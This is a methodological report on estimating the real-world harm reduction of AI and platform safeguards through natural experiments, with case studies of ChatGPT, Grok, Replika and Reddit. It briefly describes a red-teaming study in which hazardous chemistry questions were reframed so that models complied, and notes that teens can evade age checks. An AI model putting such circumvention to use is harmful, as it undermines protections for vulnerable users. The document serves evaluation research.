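# Measuring the real-world effects of AI safeguards with natural experiments

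## What it means for an AI safeguard to work in the world

An AI safeguard is any measure that a provider applies to a deployed AI system to reduce harm. Examples include refusing some requests, blocking some messages with filters, keeping certain features from minors, and closing the accounts of people who break the rules. Most published figures on these measures describe how the product behaves. It is harder to find out whether a safeguard reduces harm to people, such as whether fewer people injure themselves because a company added a self-harm filter to its chatbot.

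OpenAI made a change of roughly this kind to ChatGPT in 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that replies falling short of the company's own standards became about 65% rarer in live conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who rated answers to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers than from an older model, GPT-4o. The company also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. None of these figures measures injuries, and the update's effect on injuries can't be calculated from them. That would require some way of finding out what would have happened to the same people without the update.

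### How safeguards reach users

A usage policy is the provider's written set of rules on what users may do with the system. For example, *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) states that OpenAI's policies prohibit scams and the promotion of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A rule like this doesn't change what users see until the provider enforces it by some other means.

Trained refusals are part of the model, which learns in training to decline certain requests. Everyone who uses that version gets the new behaviour at once, together with whatever else changed in the release. For self-harm, the refusal usually comes with a source of help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a model that declines to give instructions and shows the details of a local crisis line.

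Filters run alongside the chatbot's underlying model. Many rely on a safety classifier, a second model that scores a message or output for harmfulness. A score above a set level triggers an action, such as blocking the message. A company can switch a filter on in one country or one app without changing the underlying model.

OpenAI has to sort its users by age before it can apply age limits. ChatGPT for Teens covers anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 and anyone whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The company can then tighten the rules for that group alone, and it has since done so for questions about firearms, including ones that look harmless, as Chen reported in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026). Account bans, by contrast, apply to one person at a time. For example, OpenAI revokes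 people's access when it detects them trying to use its tools to plan violence, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*.

These details determine who gets a safeguard and who doesn't, and so which people a researcher could compare. Several safeguards can also change at once. OpenAI's 2025 announcement covered a retrained model, wider access to crisis hotlines, rerouting of sensitive conversations to safer models, and reminders to take a break. If injuries had fallen that autumn, it would have been hard to say which of these changes caused the drop.

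### Four levels of outcome

A safeguard can succeed or fail at four different places between the chatbot and the injury.

| Level of outcome | Self-harm filter | Filter against writing scam messages |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The chatbot stops giving dangerous instructions | The chatbot stops drafting fake bank emails |
| Behaviour on the service | The user rephrases the request, calms down, or leaves | The scammer disguises the task or gives up on the chatbot |
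| Behaviour elsewhere | The user calls a crisis line, or finds the instructions on a forum | The scammer switches to another model or writes the emails by hand |
| Harm to people | Injuries and deaths | Money lost by victims |

A safeguard can succeed at one level and fail at the next. A user whom the chatbot refuses may ask a different chatbot. This is called displacement, when harmful activity moves to another service, tool or time instead of ending. The user may also have been benefiting from the conversation, in which case an abrupt refusal could make matters worse.

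Even a safeguard that works as intended can greatly reduce dangerous answers while only slightly reducing harm. In an invented example, 1,000 people in crisis write to a chatbot and 100 get a dangerous answer. A safeguard cuts that to 35, a 65% reduction. If one in 50 dangerous answers leads to an injury, and 40 of the 1,000 people would injure themselves whatever the chatbot said, injuries fall from 42 to 40.7, or about 3%. Other assumptions would give a bigger effect, and we can't tell from the 65% figure alone which assumptions are right.

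Benchmarks score a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts, and red-teamers deliberately try to elicit harmful output. Both methods measure only the model's output. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, rewrote questions about hazardous chemistry as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and three other leading models of the time complied with fewer than 15%. They want companies to test models both before and after adding safeguards, which would show fairly clearly how a safeguard changes a model's behavior, but not whether it led anyone to abandon a real plan.

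Newer safeguards are supported by the same sort of evidence. In 2026 OpenAI introduced short notes that carry warning signs over from one conversation to later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 39% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases, measured on test conversations that imitate high-risk situations. Critics of the company also rely on tests. The child safety group Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after testing the chatbot and finding failures in five areas, as Bonifacic reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026).

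Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, argue that output tests can miss harms that build up over months of use, such as emotional dependence, because each reply may pass a safety test while the relationship as a whole does damage. Finding manipulative language in a reply also doesn't establish that it changed anybody's decision. But if experiments with people first establish that a certain pattern of replies causes a certain harm, testing for that pattern becomes a reasonable substitute for measuring the harm. For most safeguards, nobody has published evidence of such a link.

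Little AI research extends beyond the laboratory. The AI Disclosures Project, a group at the Social Science Research Council in New York, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts for high-risk topics in deployment, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucination. After giving each institution credit only for its share of a paper's authors, they found such topics in 67 of 1,527 corporate papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 academic ones (6%). Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering.

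The percentages are rough because a keyword search counts a laboratory benchmark of hallucinations as deployment research and misses a study of live users that uses other words. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary for general readers, overstates the result when it says that 96% of corporate "safety" output stops before deployment. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which aren't about safety. The count of four is harder to dismiss, even allowing for papers that have appeared since March 2025.

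### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians have a compact way of writing down what "because of the filter" means. For any one user, let Y(1) be the number of injuries over the next year if the filter acts on that user's conversations, and Y(0) the number if it doesn't. The causal effect of the filter on that user is the difference:

Y(1) − Y(0)

A negative number means that the filter prevented injuries. But each user lives through only one of the two years. If the filter acted, Y(1) is on record and Y(0) is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the change. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In daily life, people get around it by making assumptions. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because they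 assume that rooms don't light up by themselves. We can't make a similar assumption about what would have happened to a distressed person over twelve months.

Holland also stressed that an effect is relative to some alternative. For a new self-harm filter, Y(0) is usually the outcome with a chatbot that already has some protection. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so the effect of a later filter is only what it adds to those refusals. That effect could be tiny even if the safeguards together have a large one.

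Researchers can't measure individual effects, so they try to estimate the average causal effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population. This equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), so each mean can be estimated from different people. The result depends on which people are used for each. In an invented example, five people use a chatbot whose filter steps in when a classifier scores someone's messages as high-risk. It steps in for Ana and Ben.

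| User | Y(0), injuries without filter | Y(1), injuries with filter | Effect | Filter acted? | Injuries on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | −2 | Yes | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | −1 | Yes | 2 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | +1 | No | 0 |
| Eli | 2 | 1 | −1 | No | 2 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 | | |

The filter works, since applying it to all five users would cut injuries from 2.0 to 1.4 per person. But a researcher sees only the last two columns, where the filtered users average 2 injuries and the unfiltered users average 1. The naive comparison gives +1, as if the filter had doubled injuries.

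A little algebra shows where the wrong sign comes from. The naive difference always splits into two parts:

naive difference = (mean effect on filtered users) + (gap in Y(0) between the groups)

The filter's mean effect on Ana and Ben is −1.5 injuries. Without any filter, they would have averaged 3.5 injuries and the others 1, a gap of 2.5. Comparing the two groups therefore gives −1.5 + 2.5 = +1. Data on five million users would give the same wrong answer, with a narrower margin of error, if the classifier sorted them in the same way.

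The gap arises from confounding, which means that some factor influences both who gets the treatment and how things turn out. In the example, that factor is how much danger a user was already in. The classifier decides which group each user goes into, a process called selection, but users and their families can also do the selecting. Parents who link their account to a teenager's and switch on the controls probably differ from parents who don't, in ways that affect the teenager's safety regardless of any software. *Natural Experiments*, a 2017 review of public health methods by Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues, calls such selective exposure a key challenge for the field.

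Changes over time can also confound a comparison. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), researchers showed people real-time warnings about risks in their chatbot conversations and compared their behaviour from week to week. They did not attribute the changes to the warnings, since participants might have brought different tasks to the chatbot in different weeks, or become more careful because they knew that someone was studying chatbot risks. The study also logged behaviour only on the chatbots it supported.

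The filter would have hurt Dev (see his row), and an average can hide a lot of this kind of harm. In a worked example from Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), heart transplants have no average effect on deaths in a family of 20, yet they kill six people and save six others. The book also gives two conditions that Y(1) and Y(0) must meet to be well defined. First, the treatment must have only one version, a condition that is hard to meet when a safeguard bundles hotlines, reminders and retraining. Second, one person's outcome must not depend on whether someone else is treated. Scam filters break the second condition because they act on the scammer, while the loss falls on a stranger. For these filters, it makes more sense to count losses across a whole town or country than user by user.

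### What counts as a natural experiment

The cleanest remedy for confounding is a randomised experiment, in which the researcher assigns the filter by a lottery with known odds. Because assignment doesn't depend on how much danger anyone is in, the gap in Y(0) between people with and without the filter is zero on average. A bare correlation does nothing to remove confounding. People who see more crisis messages may injure themselves more often, but this could be because people already in more danger see more of these messages.

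A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some people, places or periods to a change and not others, nearly at random. Labour economists brought the approach into wide use in the early 1990s. In a typical case, Scotland set a minimum price per unit of alcohol in 2018 and England did not. Individual drinkers had no say in which country got the law. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers then compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries.

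Researchers disagree about how close to random the event must be. In their guidance for British health researchers, Craig and colleagues accept any outside event that divides a population into more and less exposed groups, and treat near-random assignment as one end of a spectrum. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, thinks the comparison with randomised trials misleads people. She defines a natural experiment as one in which the researcher neither designs nor carries out the assignment and doesn't know its probabilities, and an external event puts the assignment beyond the direct control of the people or places under study. She argues that an unpredictable assignment isn't necessarily fair. If someone stacks job applications in alphabetical order, blows a fan at them and picks the ones that land on the floor, nobody can predict the exact result. But applications near the top of the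 pile have a better chance of being picked, and surnames are correlated with ethnicity and much else.

Her caution applies to AI safeguards. An outside event gives a researcher a date for comparing before and after, and some reason to believe that users didn't choose their own group, but it doesn't make the groups alike. Teenagers didn't choose OpenAI's firearms limits, although a 15-year-old could escape them by claiming to be 30 and getting past the age estimate. Teenagers and adults would also differ in their injuries even without the limits. The company also picked the date. If it acted because of a run of bad incidents, the weeks before the change were worse than usual, and some of any later improvement would have happened anyway.

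## Before-and-after studies of a policy change

The simplest way to study a policy change is to compare average outcomes before and after it. This comparison is misleading if the outcome was already rising or falling. Suppose a chatbot's users report 200 harmful replies a week at the start of the year, and the number drops by two every week for reasons unrelated to any filter. In week 20, the company adds a filter that has no effect. Reports average 181 a week over the 20 weeks before the change and 141 over the 20 weeks after it, so a researcher who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the filter reduced reports by 22%.

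An interrupted time series avoids this mistake by projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing the projection with what followed. The standard equation is:

Y_t = β₀ + β₁·Time_t + β₂·Post_t + β₃·TimeAfter_t + ε_t

Y_t is the number of reports in week t. β₀ is the level at the start (200 in the example), and β₁ is the baseline trend (−2 a week). Post_t equals 0 before the policy change and 1 from then on, so β₂ is the jump at the change. TimeAfter_t counts the weeks since the policy change, so β₃ is the change in slope. ε_t is the difference between that week's count and the sum of the other terms.

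The first two terms alone give the counterfactual. The estimated effect s weeks after the change is β₂ + β₃·s. Suppose a better filter immediately reduces weekly reports by 15, and by one more each week after that. Ten weeks after the change, the effect is −15 − 10 = −25. If the old trend would have reached 140 reports that week, the actual number is 115.

A filter that blocks messages from its first day mostly causes a sudden change in the number of reports, while a rule that users take months to learn about causes a gradual one. If people slowly find ways around a filter, reports drop and then rise again, and a study that stopped after two weeks would miss the rise. Report counts in neighbouring weeks also resemble each other, because some of the people who file reports after a news story one week keep filing them the next. Forty weeks of data therefore contain less information than 40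 unrelated measurements, so researchers have to widen their margins of error.

### What must hold

The projection is believable only if researchers know the date of the change, nothing else that affects the outcome happens at the same time, and the outcome is defined and measured the same way throughout. If a company rolls out a filter over a month, part of the effect can fall into the "before" period and distort the baseline. If it introduces a more sensitive safety classifier together with a new rule, it will detect more violations afterwards, even if its users behave better.

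These studies also assume that the old trend would have continued without the policy change. If a company acts because of a run of bad incidents, extending a straight line through the start of that spike predicts far more incidents than would have occurred without the change.

### Two quarantined communities on Reddit

When Reddit quarantined two large communities, it gave researchers a clear date for each. TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with over 250,000 subscribers, was quarantined on 28 September 2018. The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum with over 750,000, followed on 26 June 2019. Quarantine is milder than a ban. Members can keep posting, but visitors must click through a warning page, and the community disappears from search results and Reddit's feed of popular posts.

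Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, counted posts, new users and hateful words on TheRedPill and The_Donald for 180 days before and after each community's quarantine. They fitted an interrupted time series model to the counts in ten-day blocks. Their coefficients for posts and users describe changes in the logarithm of a count. The coefficient for the immediate change in posting on TheRedPill was −0.742, so posting fell to e^−0.742, or about 47.6%, of its projected level, a drop of 52%. Posting on The_Donald rose by 4%. The number of new users fell by 80% on TheRedPill and by 58% on The_Donald.

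The rate of misogynistic words on TheRedPill and of racist words on The_Donald didn't detectably change. Reddit had hoped that quarantine would push members to moderate themselves, and by this measure it failed. But people posted half as much on TheRedPill, so the total amount of misogyny there must still have roughly halved, which shows that measuring a safeguard's effect by rate or by total can lead to quite different conclusions.

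To check whether Reddit as a whole was getting quieter, the researchers ran the same analysis, for each quarantined community, on 100 others where its members also posted heavily. This is a placebo test, which repeats an analysis where no effect should exist to see how often one appears anyway. The falls in new users were extreme in the quarantined communities compared with the others. Chandrasekharan and colleagues put the odds of a chance result below 1 in 10,000, although 100 comparison communities can't support a claim much stronger than 1 in 100.

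The number of new users also fell significantly in 89 of the 100 placebo communities matched to TheRedPill and in 63 of those matched to The_Donald. The average fall was 41% in one set and 32% in the other. Chandrasekharan and colleagues think that the quarantines probably reduced new users in these communities too, since they shared members with the quarantined ones. In that case the comparison understates the effect. But if something else was driving people away from this part of Reddit, it also caused part of the drop in the quarantined communities. Dividing out a background fall of 32% to 41% would leave TheRedPill with a drop of about two-thirds and The_Donald with one of 29% to 39%. The result for TheRedPill looks safe under either reading, but the one for The_Donald is a good deal weaker than the headline figure of 58%.

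The measure of new users is also flawed, because it counts anyone who hadn't posted earlier in the data as new, including old members who return after a long silence. As the months pass, fewer old members can be miscounted this way because more of them have already appeared in the data. The same flaw affects the counts for the comparison communities, so comparing against them helps account for it.

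### A riot on the same date

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) followed a panel of more than 500,000 active users through these weeks. Misinformation necessarily fell among the removed users, but it also fell among people who had followed them and stayed on the site.

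The researchers could not tell how much of the fall the removals had caused, because the riot had also changed what people wanted to post and some users who spread misinformation had left Twitter on their own. More data on daily posts can't separate two causes that occur within days of each other. AI companies are likely to create the same problem whenever they tighten a safeguard right after a scandal.

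### Placebo dates at Weibo

A researcher without comparison communities can still run placebo tests on earlier dates. Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users attach correction notes to misleading posts, and on 7 May 2025 it began paying 5 to 50 yuan for eligible notes. In *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) fitted a trend to the 90 days before the payments and projected it over the next 90. Users wrote 140% more notes than projected. The number of comments on the notes was 61.7% below the projection (90% interval, 39% to 74% below).

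The number of comments rose from 124 a day before the payments to 146 a day after. The estimated 61.7% loss is relative to a projected trend that averaged 382 comments a day, about three times the earlier level. The credibility of that estimate depends on whether comments would have roughly tripled within months if Weibo had paid nobody.

Lin and colleagues tested their method by pretending that the payments had begun on each of 19 earlier dates, three weeks apart, between January 2024 and January 2025. They repeated the whole analysis each time and ranked the real result among the false ones:

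p = (1 + number of placebo dates with an effect at least as large, in either direction) / 20

With 19 placebo dates, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. The rise in notes reached that minimum because it was larger than any departure from the projection at the placebo dates. For comments, p was 0.20 because three placebo dates produced larger departures than the real date did. All three were upward, so no placebo date produced a shortfall as large as the real one.

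Whether the drop in comments lies within ordinary variation therefore depends on how one counts. The two-sided test somewhat understates how unusual the drop is, because a count can't fall more than 100% below a projection but can overshoot it by any amount. Comments ended up at 38% of their projection. The proportionally equal overshoot would be 161%, yet the test treats any overshoot above 61.7% as more extreme. But the placebo windows overlap heavily, so the 19 dates provide much less evidence than 19 independent tests would. Lin and colleagues advise caution about the comment figure, and that seems right, mainly because the projection is so steep. When they fitted a version of the equation above, they found no clear jump in comments on 7 May, only a downward change in slope.

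One of their measures was also inconsistent over time, because they counted each note's likes, comments and reposts when they collected the data, and older notes had had longer to accumulate them. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated fall in engagement per note from 1.42 to as little as 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, but a clear fall remained.

Placebo dates are easy to test, but they require a long history with few other changes. The first placebo window at Weibo starts in October 2023, more than 18 months before the payments. A chatbot company may release several models in that time. Many of its placebo dates would fall on or near real changes, which would make the false effects look larger than they should.

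### Grok's images in January 2026

In December 2025, users of X increasingly asked Grok, the chatbot of X's sister company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 images that Grok generated on X between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. Its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% of them showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, which AI Forensics took as a sign that X had put some safeguards in place.

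The fall is large, and the outcome measured is closer to real harm than those behind most AI safety figures. Almost all the requests were replies to other people's posts, so such an image often had an identifiable victim who could see it. But there are only two measurements, with no earlier data to show a trend, and a lot happened between them.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation |
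| 3 January | Elon Musk warns that users who make illegal content with Grok will face consequences |
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its first analysis |
| 9 January | X restricts image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | The British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics measures a share below 10% |
| 15 January | X announces measures against intimate images of people |

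The paywall of 9 January matters most because it changed who was using the tool. Verified users made 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of verified users' images showed people in minimal attire both before and after the paywall, against 65% of unverified users' images. The overall share in December would have been 0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65%, or about 53%. Removing the unverified users would then have cut it to 10% without any filter. The real gap between the groups may have been much smaller. Comparing verified users' images in December with those in mid-January would be an obvious check, but AI Forensics don't report that comparison in the brief.

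A share also doesn't show how many images there were. If the total number had doubled while the share fell from 53% to 10%, the number of images in minimal attire would have dropped by 62%. If the paywall had cut the total by four-fifths, the drop would have been 96%. Both cases fit the published percentages, and the difference between them is considerable for the people in the photographs. AI Forensics also doesn't give the size of the January sample.

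X's announcement came after the measured fall, so its date can't be used as the date of the change. The company said on 15 January that it had already implemented its measures. That may well be true, but outsiders don't know which day they began. An interrupted time series centred on 15 January would include much of the improvement in the baseline and could make it look as if the safeguard did nothing. A better study would use daily counts, separate users by subscription, and look for breaks on 9 January and on whatever day X switched on its filter.

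The fall also covers only Grok's replies on X. AI Forensics had found more explicit material coming from Grok's own site and app, and as of 20 January people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of others. The figures make it fairly likely that something X did reduced the problem on X. But they can't separate the effects of the filter, the paywall and users' fear of prosecution, or rule out that some of the activity moved to Grok's site and app.

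### Replika and the removal of erotic role-play

There are more careful before-and-after studies of safeguards on companion chatbots, although most examine the harm that a safeguard does. Replika is an app that offers users an artificial friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, so companions that had flirted with users a week earlier now replied "let's change the subject".

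*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to classify 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities about the app as positive, negative or neutral. After 3 February, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 per day and positive posts from 24 to 60. Total posts per day roughly quadrupled, so the share of negative posts rose by only 11 percentage points.

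The researchers compared averages instead of fitting a trend, but they added two checks. The negative share had fallen by one point in the same weeks of 2022, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. It also fell by four points around a different Replika update in June 2023, so users don't protest at every update. But a single placebo date is little evidence of how often such a rise occurs by chance.

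A bigger problem is that the cut-off is also the date of the regulator's order. Users could have been reacting to the news, to the threat of a €20 million fine against a company they depended on, or to the loss of the feature. The company may also have adjusted its filters several times afterwards. Even so, many posts described sexual rejection and heartbreak, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention lines. A legal notice in Italy seems very unlikely to have had that effect by itself.

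On 24 March, Replika reversed the change for people who had joined before February, letting them return to the old version. A reversal is valuable in this kind of study because it gives a second date with the opposite prediction. If losing role-play caused the distress, distress should fall when role-play comes back, and fall more among users who were eligible to return. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't test this with the posts because their main data stop at the end of February.

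Later writers have given the mental health result too much weight. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a fivefold rise in the share of posts related to mental health, from 0.13% before the update to 0.65% after it. Applied to the number of posts that De Freitas and colleagues collected, those shares would come to about four posts before the change and 63 after it. The increase is probably real, but a couple more or fewer posts before the change would greatly alter the fivefold figure.

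### Thirty disruptions of AI companions

Pooling many events reduces the risk that a result is a fluke. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI companion. They include Replika's removal of role-play, Character.AI's limits on minors, and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. Nineteen of the events had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit to study. For these, the paper analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 communities, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after.

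Classifiers labelled each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts and loneliness, and a word list scored the language of grief. Like the equation above, the model has a baseline, a trend, a jump and a change of slope for every event. It also includes daily readings from three unrelated communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to account for shifts in mood across Reddit. The model estimates all 19 events together and pulls each result partway towards the average, so that a small, noisy community can't dominate.

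| Expression in posts | Jump in odds at the disruption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

The interval for suicidal expression crosses zero, so the data are compatible with no change. Even so, Do and colleagues list it as a finding because they used a different standard, under which they expect no more than 5% of their listed effects to point in the wrong direction. An increase is therefore more likely than a decrease, but its size is very uncertain. The figures are changes in odds. If 2% of posts had shown suicidal thoughts before a disruption, an 11.5% increase in the odds would raise that to about 2.2%.

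The differences between events were larger. When a change removed something users relied on to maintain the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, the increase in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger than for other changes (interval 10% to 91%). When companies offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations, the increase in expressions of loneliness was 49% larger. The statistical model included four such characteristics but only 19 events, so a few unusual events could account for either result.

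A more serious concern is how Do and colleagues selected events. They included a change only if users had a documented negative reaction or lost access to their companion altogether. They did this to leave out routine updates, but it means they partly selected events by the outcome they then measured. Suppose a company tightens a filter ten times and users protest twice. The study would include the two changes that drew protests and leave out the other eight, so we could learn little from the average about what to expect from an eleventh. The researchers acknowledge that their list may overrepresent visible controversies.

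A small number of people can create a visible controversy. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 posts from 381 accounts in the #Keep4o campaign against the withdrawal of GPT-4o. The study describes how these users argued but doesn't estimate how the withdrawal affected anyone. Their grief may have been sincere, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and these posts don't show how the others felt.

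The mix of people posting can also change abruptly, as it did with Grok. After a disruption, distressed users may be more likely to post than contented ones, so the share of anxious posts can rise even if nobody has become more anxious. Following the same accounts before and after would help. The dates of the changes are uncertain too, because some rolled out gradually and others were leaked or announced beforehand. The classifiers also make errors, perhaps more when users suddenly start writing about a chatbot's "death".

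Safety or regulation was a reason for only half of the 30 events. The others were mostly business decisions, such as bankruptcies, and ordinary product updates. The averages combine all of these, so they don't isolate the effect of safeguards.

Even for the true safeguards, the study measures side effects. Italy's regulator was worried about children receiving sexual messages, and Character.AI restricted minors after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. A forum for companion users may contain daily posts from an adult who misses a partner, but it won't show which children were spared sexual messages. A safeguard could therefore prevent a good deal of harm and still look purely damaging in this data. To weigh the harm prevented against the side effects, researchers would need records that only the companies have, such as the number of sexual conversations with minors' accounts in the same weeks.

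## Comparing affected users with unaffected ones

An interrupted time series can't separate the effect of a new filter from the effects of anything else that happened in the same week. A comparison group helps because its members lived through the same news, holidays and model releases without getting the filter. Difference-in-differences estimates the filter's effect by subtracting the comparison group's change over time from the treated group's change.

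Suppose a company launches a filter in one country but not in a similar country next door. It counts the messages its safety classifier flags per 100,000 users in each country.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the filter | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Country without it | 82 | 70 | −12 |
| Difference | −2 | −20 | −18 |

Looking only at the first country gives an effect of −30, but flagged messages also fell by 12 where nobody got a filter. Comparing the two countries after the launch gives −20, but a gap of 2 already existed. Difference-in-differences removes both errors:

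(50 − 80) − (70 − 82) = −30 − (−12) = −18

If the first country's figure had changed as its neighbour's did, it would have fallen from 80 to 68. It fell to 50, which is 18 lower.

A naive comparison of filtered and unfiltered users is wrong by the gap between their levels of Y(0), the outcome without the filter. Difference-in-differences is wrong only if the two groups' Y(0) would have changed by different amounts:

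estimate = (mean effect on the treated group) + (change in its Y(0) − change in the comparison group's Y(0))

Affected and unaffected users can start at different levels, as long as both groups would have changed by the same amount without the intervention. Economists call this assumption parallel trends.

Researchers usually get the estimate from a regression, which also supplies a margin of error and can take in many groups and dates:

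Y = β₀ + β₁·Post + β₂·Treated + β₃·(Post × Treated) + ε

Post equals 1 after the launch, and Treated equals 1 in the country with the filter. In the example, β₀ is the neighbour's starting level (82), β₁ is its change (−12), β₂ is the initial gap between the countries (−2), and β₃ is the estimated effect (−18).

### Checking parallel trends

Nobody can observe how many messages would have been flagged in the first country without the filter, so researchers compare trends in the two countries before the launch. If flagged messages rose and fell together for a year, the same factors probably affect both countries, and it's reasonable to expect that to continue.

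This is only indirect evidence. The countries could move together for a year and then diverge because one of them holds an election in the launch month, or because the company chose the first country after a run of bad incidents there. Noisy data can also hide a drift. If the first country had been improving relative to its neighbour by one flagged message a month while the monthly counts varied by ten, a test for different trends might well not detect it. Over the next year, that drift alone would create a gap of 12 flagged messages, two-thirds of the estimated effect.

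It helps to work out how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, Rambachan and Roth (2023) use past departures from parallel trends to judge how large later ones could be. Suppose the gap between the two countries had never shifted by more than 4 from one period to the next before the launch. If other causes could have shifted it by up to 4 in either direction after the launch, the effect lies between −22 and −14, before allowing for sampling error. For the effect to be zero, those causes would have had to shift the gap by 18, more than four times the largest earlier shift.

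The assumption also depends on whether change is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Suppose the neighbouring country had started at 160 and fallen to 136, a drop of 24, or 15%. If the first country would also have dropped by 24 without the filter, it would have reached 56, and the filter's effect is −6. If it would have dropped by 15%, it would have reached 68, and the effect is −18. Choosing a comparison group that starts at a similar level avoids most of this problem.

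### Spillover into the comparison group

The design also fails if the filter affects people in the comparison group, which is called spillover. Suppose scammers wrote many of the flagged messages, and some of them moved to the country without the filter. Without them, that country's rate would have fallen to 65 flagged messages per 100,000 users instead of 70. The filter's true effect in the first country is then −30 − (−17) = −13, so the estimate of −18 overstates the reduction. The filter also raised the second country's rate by 5, so if the countries are the same size, the net reduction is 8 flagged messages for every 100,000 users in each country.

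Spillover can also bias the estimate in the other direction. If some scammers worked in both countries and the filter made them give up, the filter caused part of the neighbour's fall, and subtracting that fall would make the filter look weaker than it is. A similar bias may affect comparisons between Germany and Austria. The University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter* describes a project that compared migration-related tweets in the two countries before and after a German law on hate speech. Austrians read and answer German tweets, so a calmer discussion in Germany could have calmed the Austrian one.

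A comparison group can also receive a treatment of its own. Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, went offline in January 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it, and returned a month later with stricter rules. Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift*, compared the toxicity of its posts in the 11 months before and after with a random sample of tweets. Every type of toxicity they measured fell on Parler relative to Twitter. They assumed that Twitter hadn't changed its policies, although it had just removed a large number of accounts after the Capitol riot. If these removals made Twitter less toxic, Parler improved by more than the study estimated, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not.

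### Reddit's bans of 2015 and 2020

In 2015 Reddit banned several communities, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and the racist forum r/CoonTown. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) drew up a list of hateful words typical of these two forums. They counted those words in posts by the forums' users before and after the bans, and compared these users with similar users of forums that Reddit left open. More users of the banned forums left Reddit than expected from the comparison group. Those who stayed cut their use of the listed words by at least 80%, and the communities they moved to didn't become noticeably more hateful.

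In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 more communities in the Great Ban, and the measured improvement was much smaller. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) compared 16,540 regular users of 15 popular banned communities with about 17,000 users of three large forums that stayed open, r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics. The researchers collected what the users of the banned communities wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban, and a classifier scored each comment's toxicity from 0 to 1.

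Of the banned communities' users, 15.6% stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 1.8% of the control group. Among those who stayed, average toxicity fell from 0.147 to 0.141 for the banned communities' users and from 0.120 to 0.119 for the control group. The published estimate of the effect is −0.006, a reduction of about 4%, although these rounded averages give −0.005.

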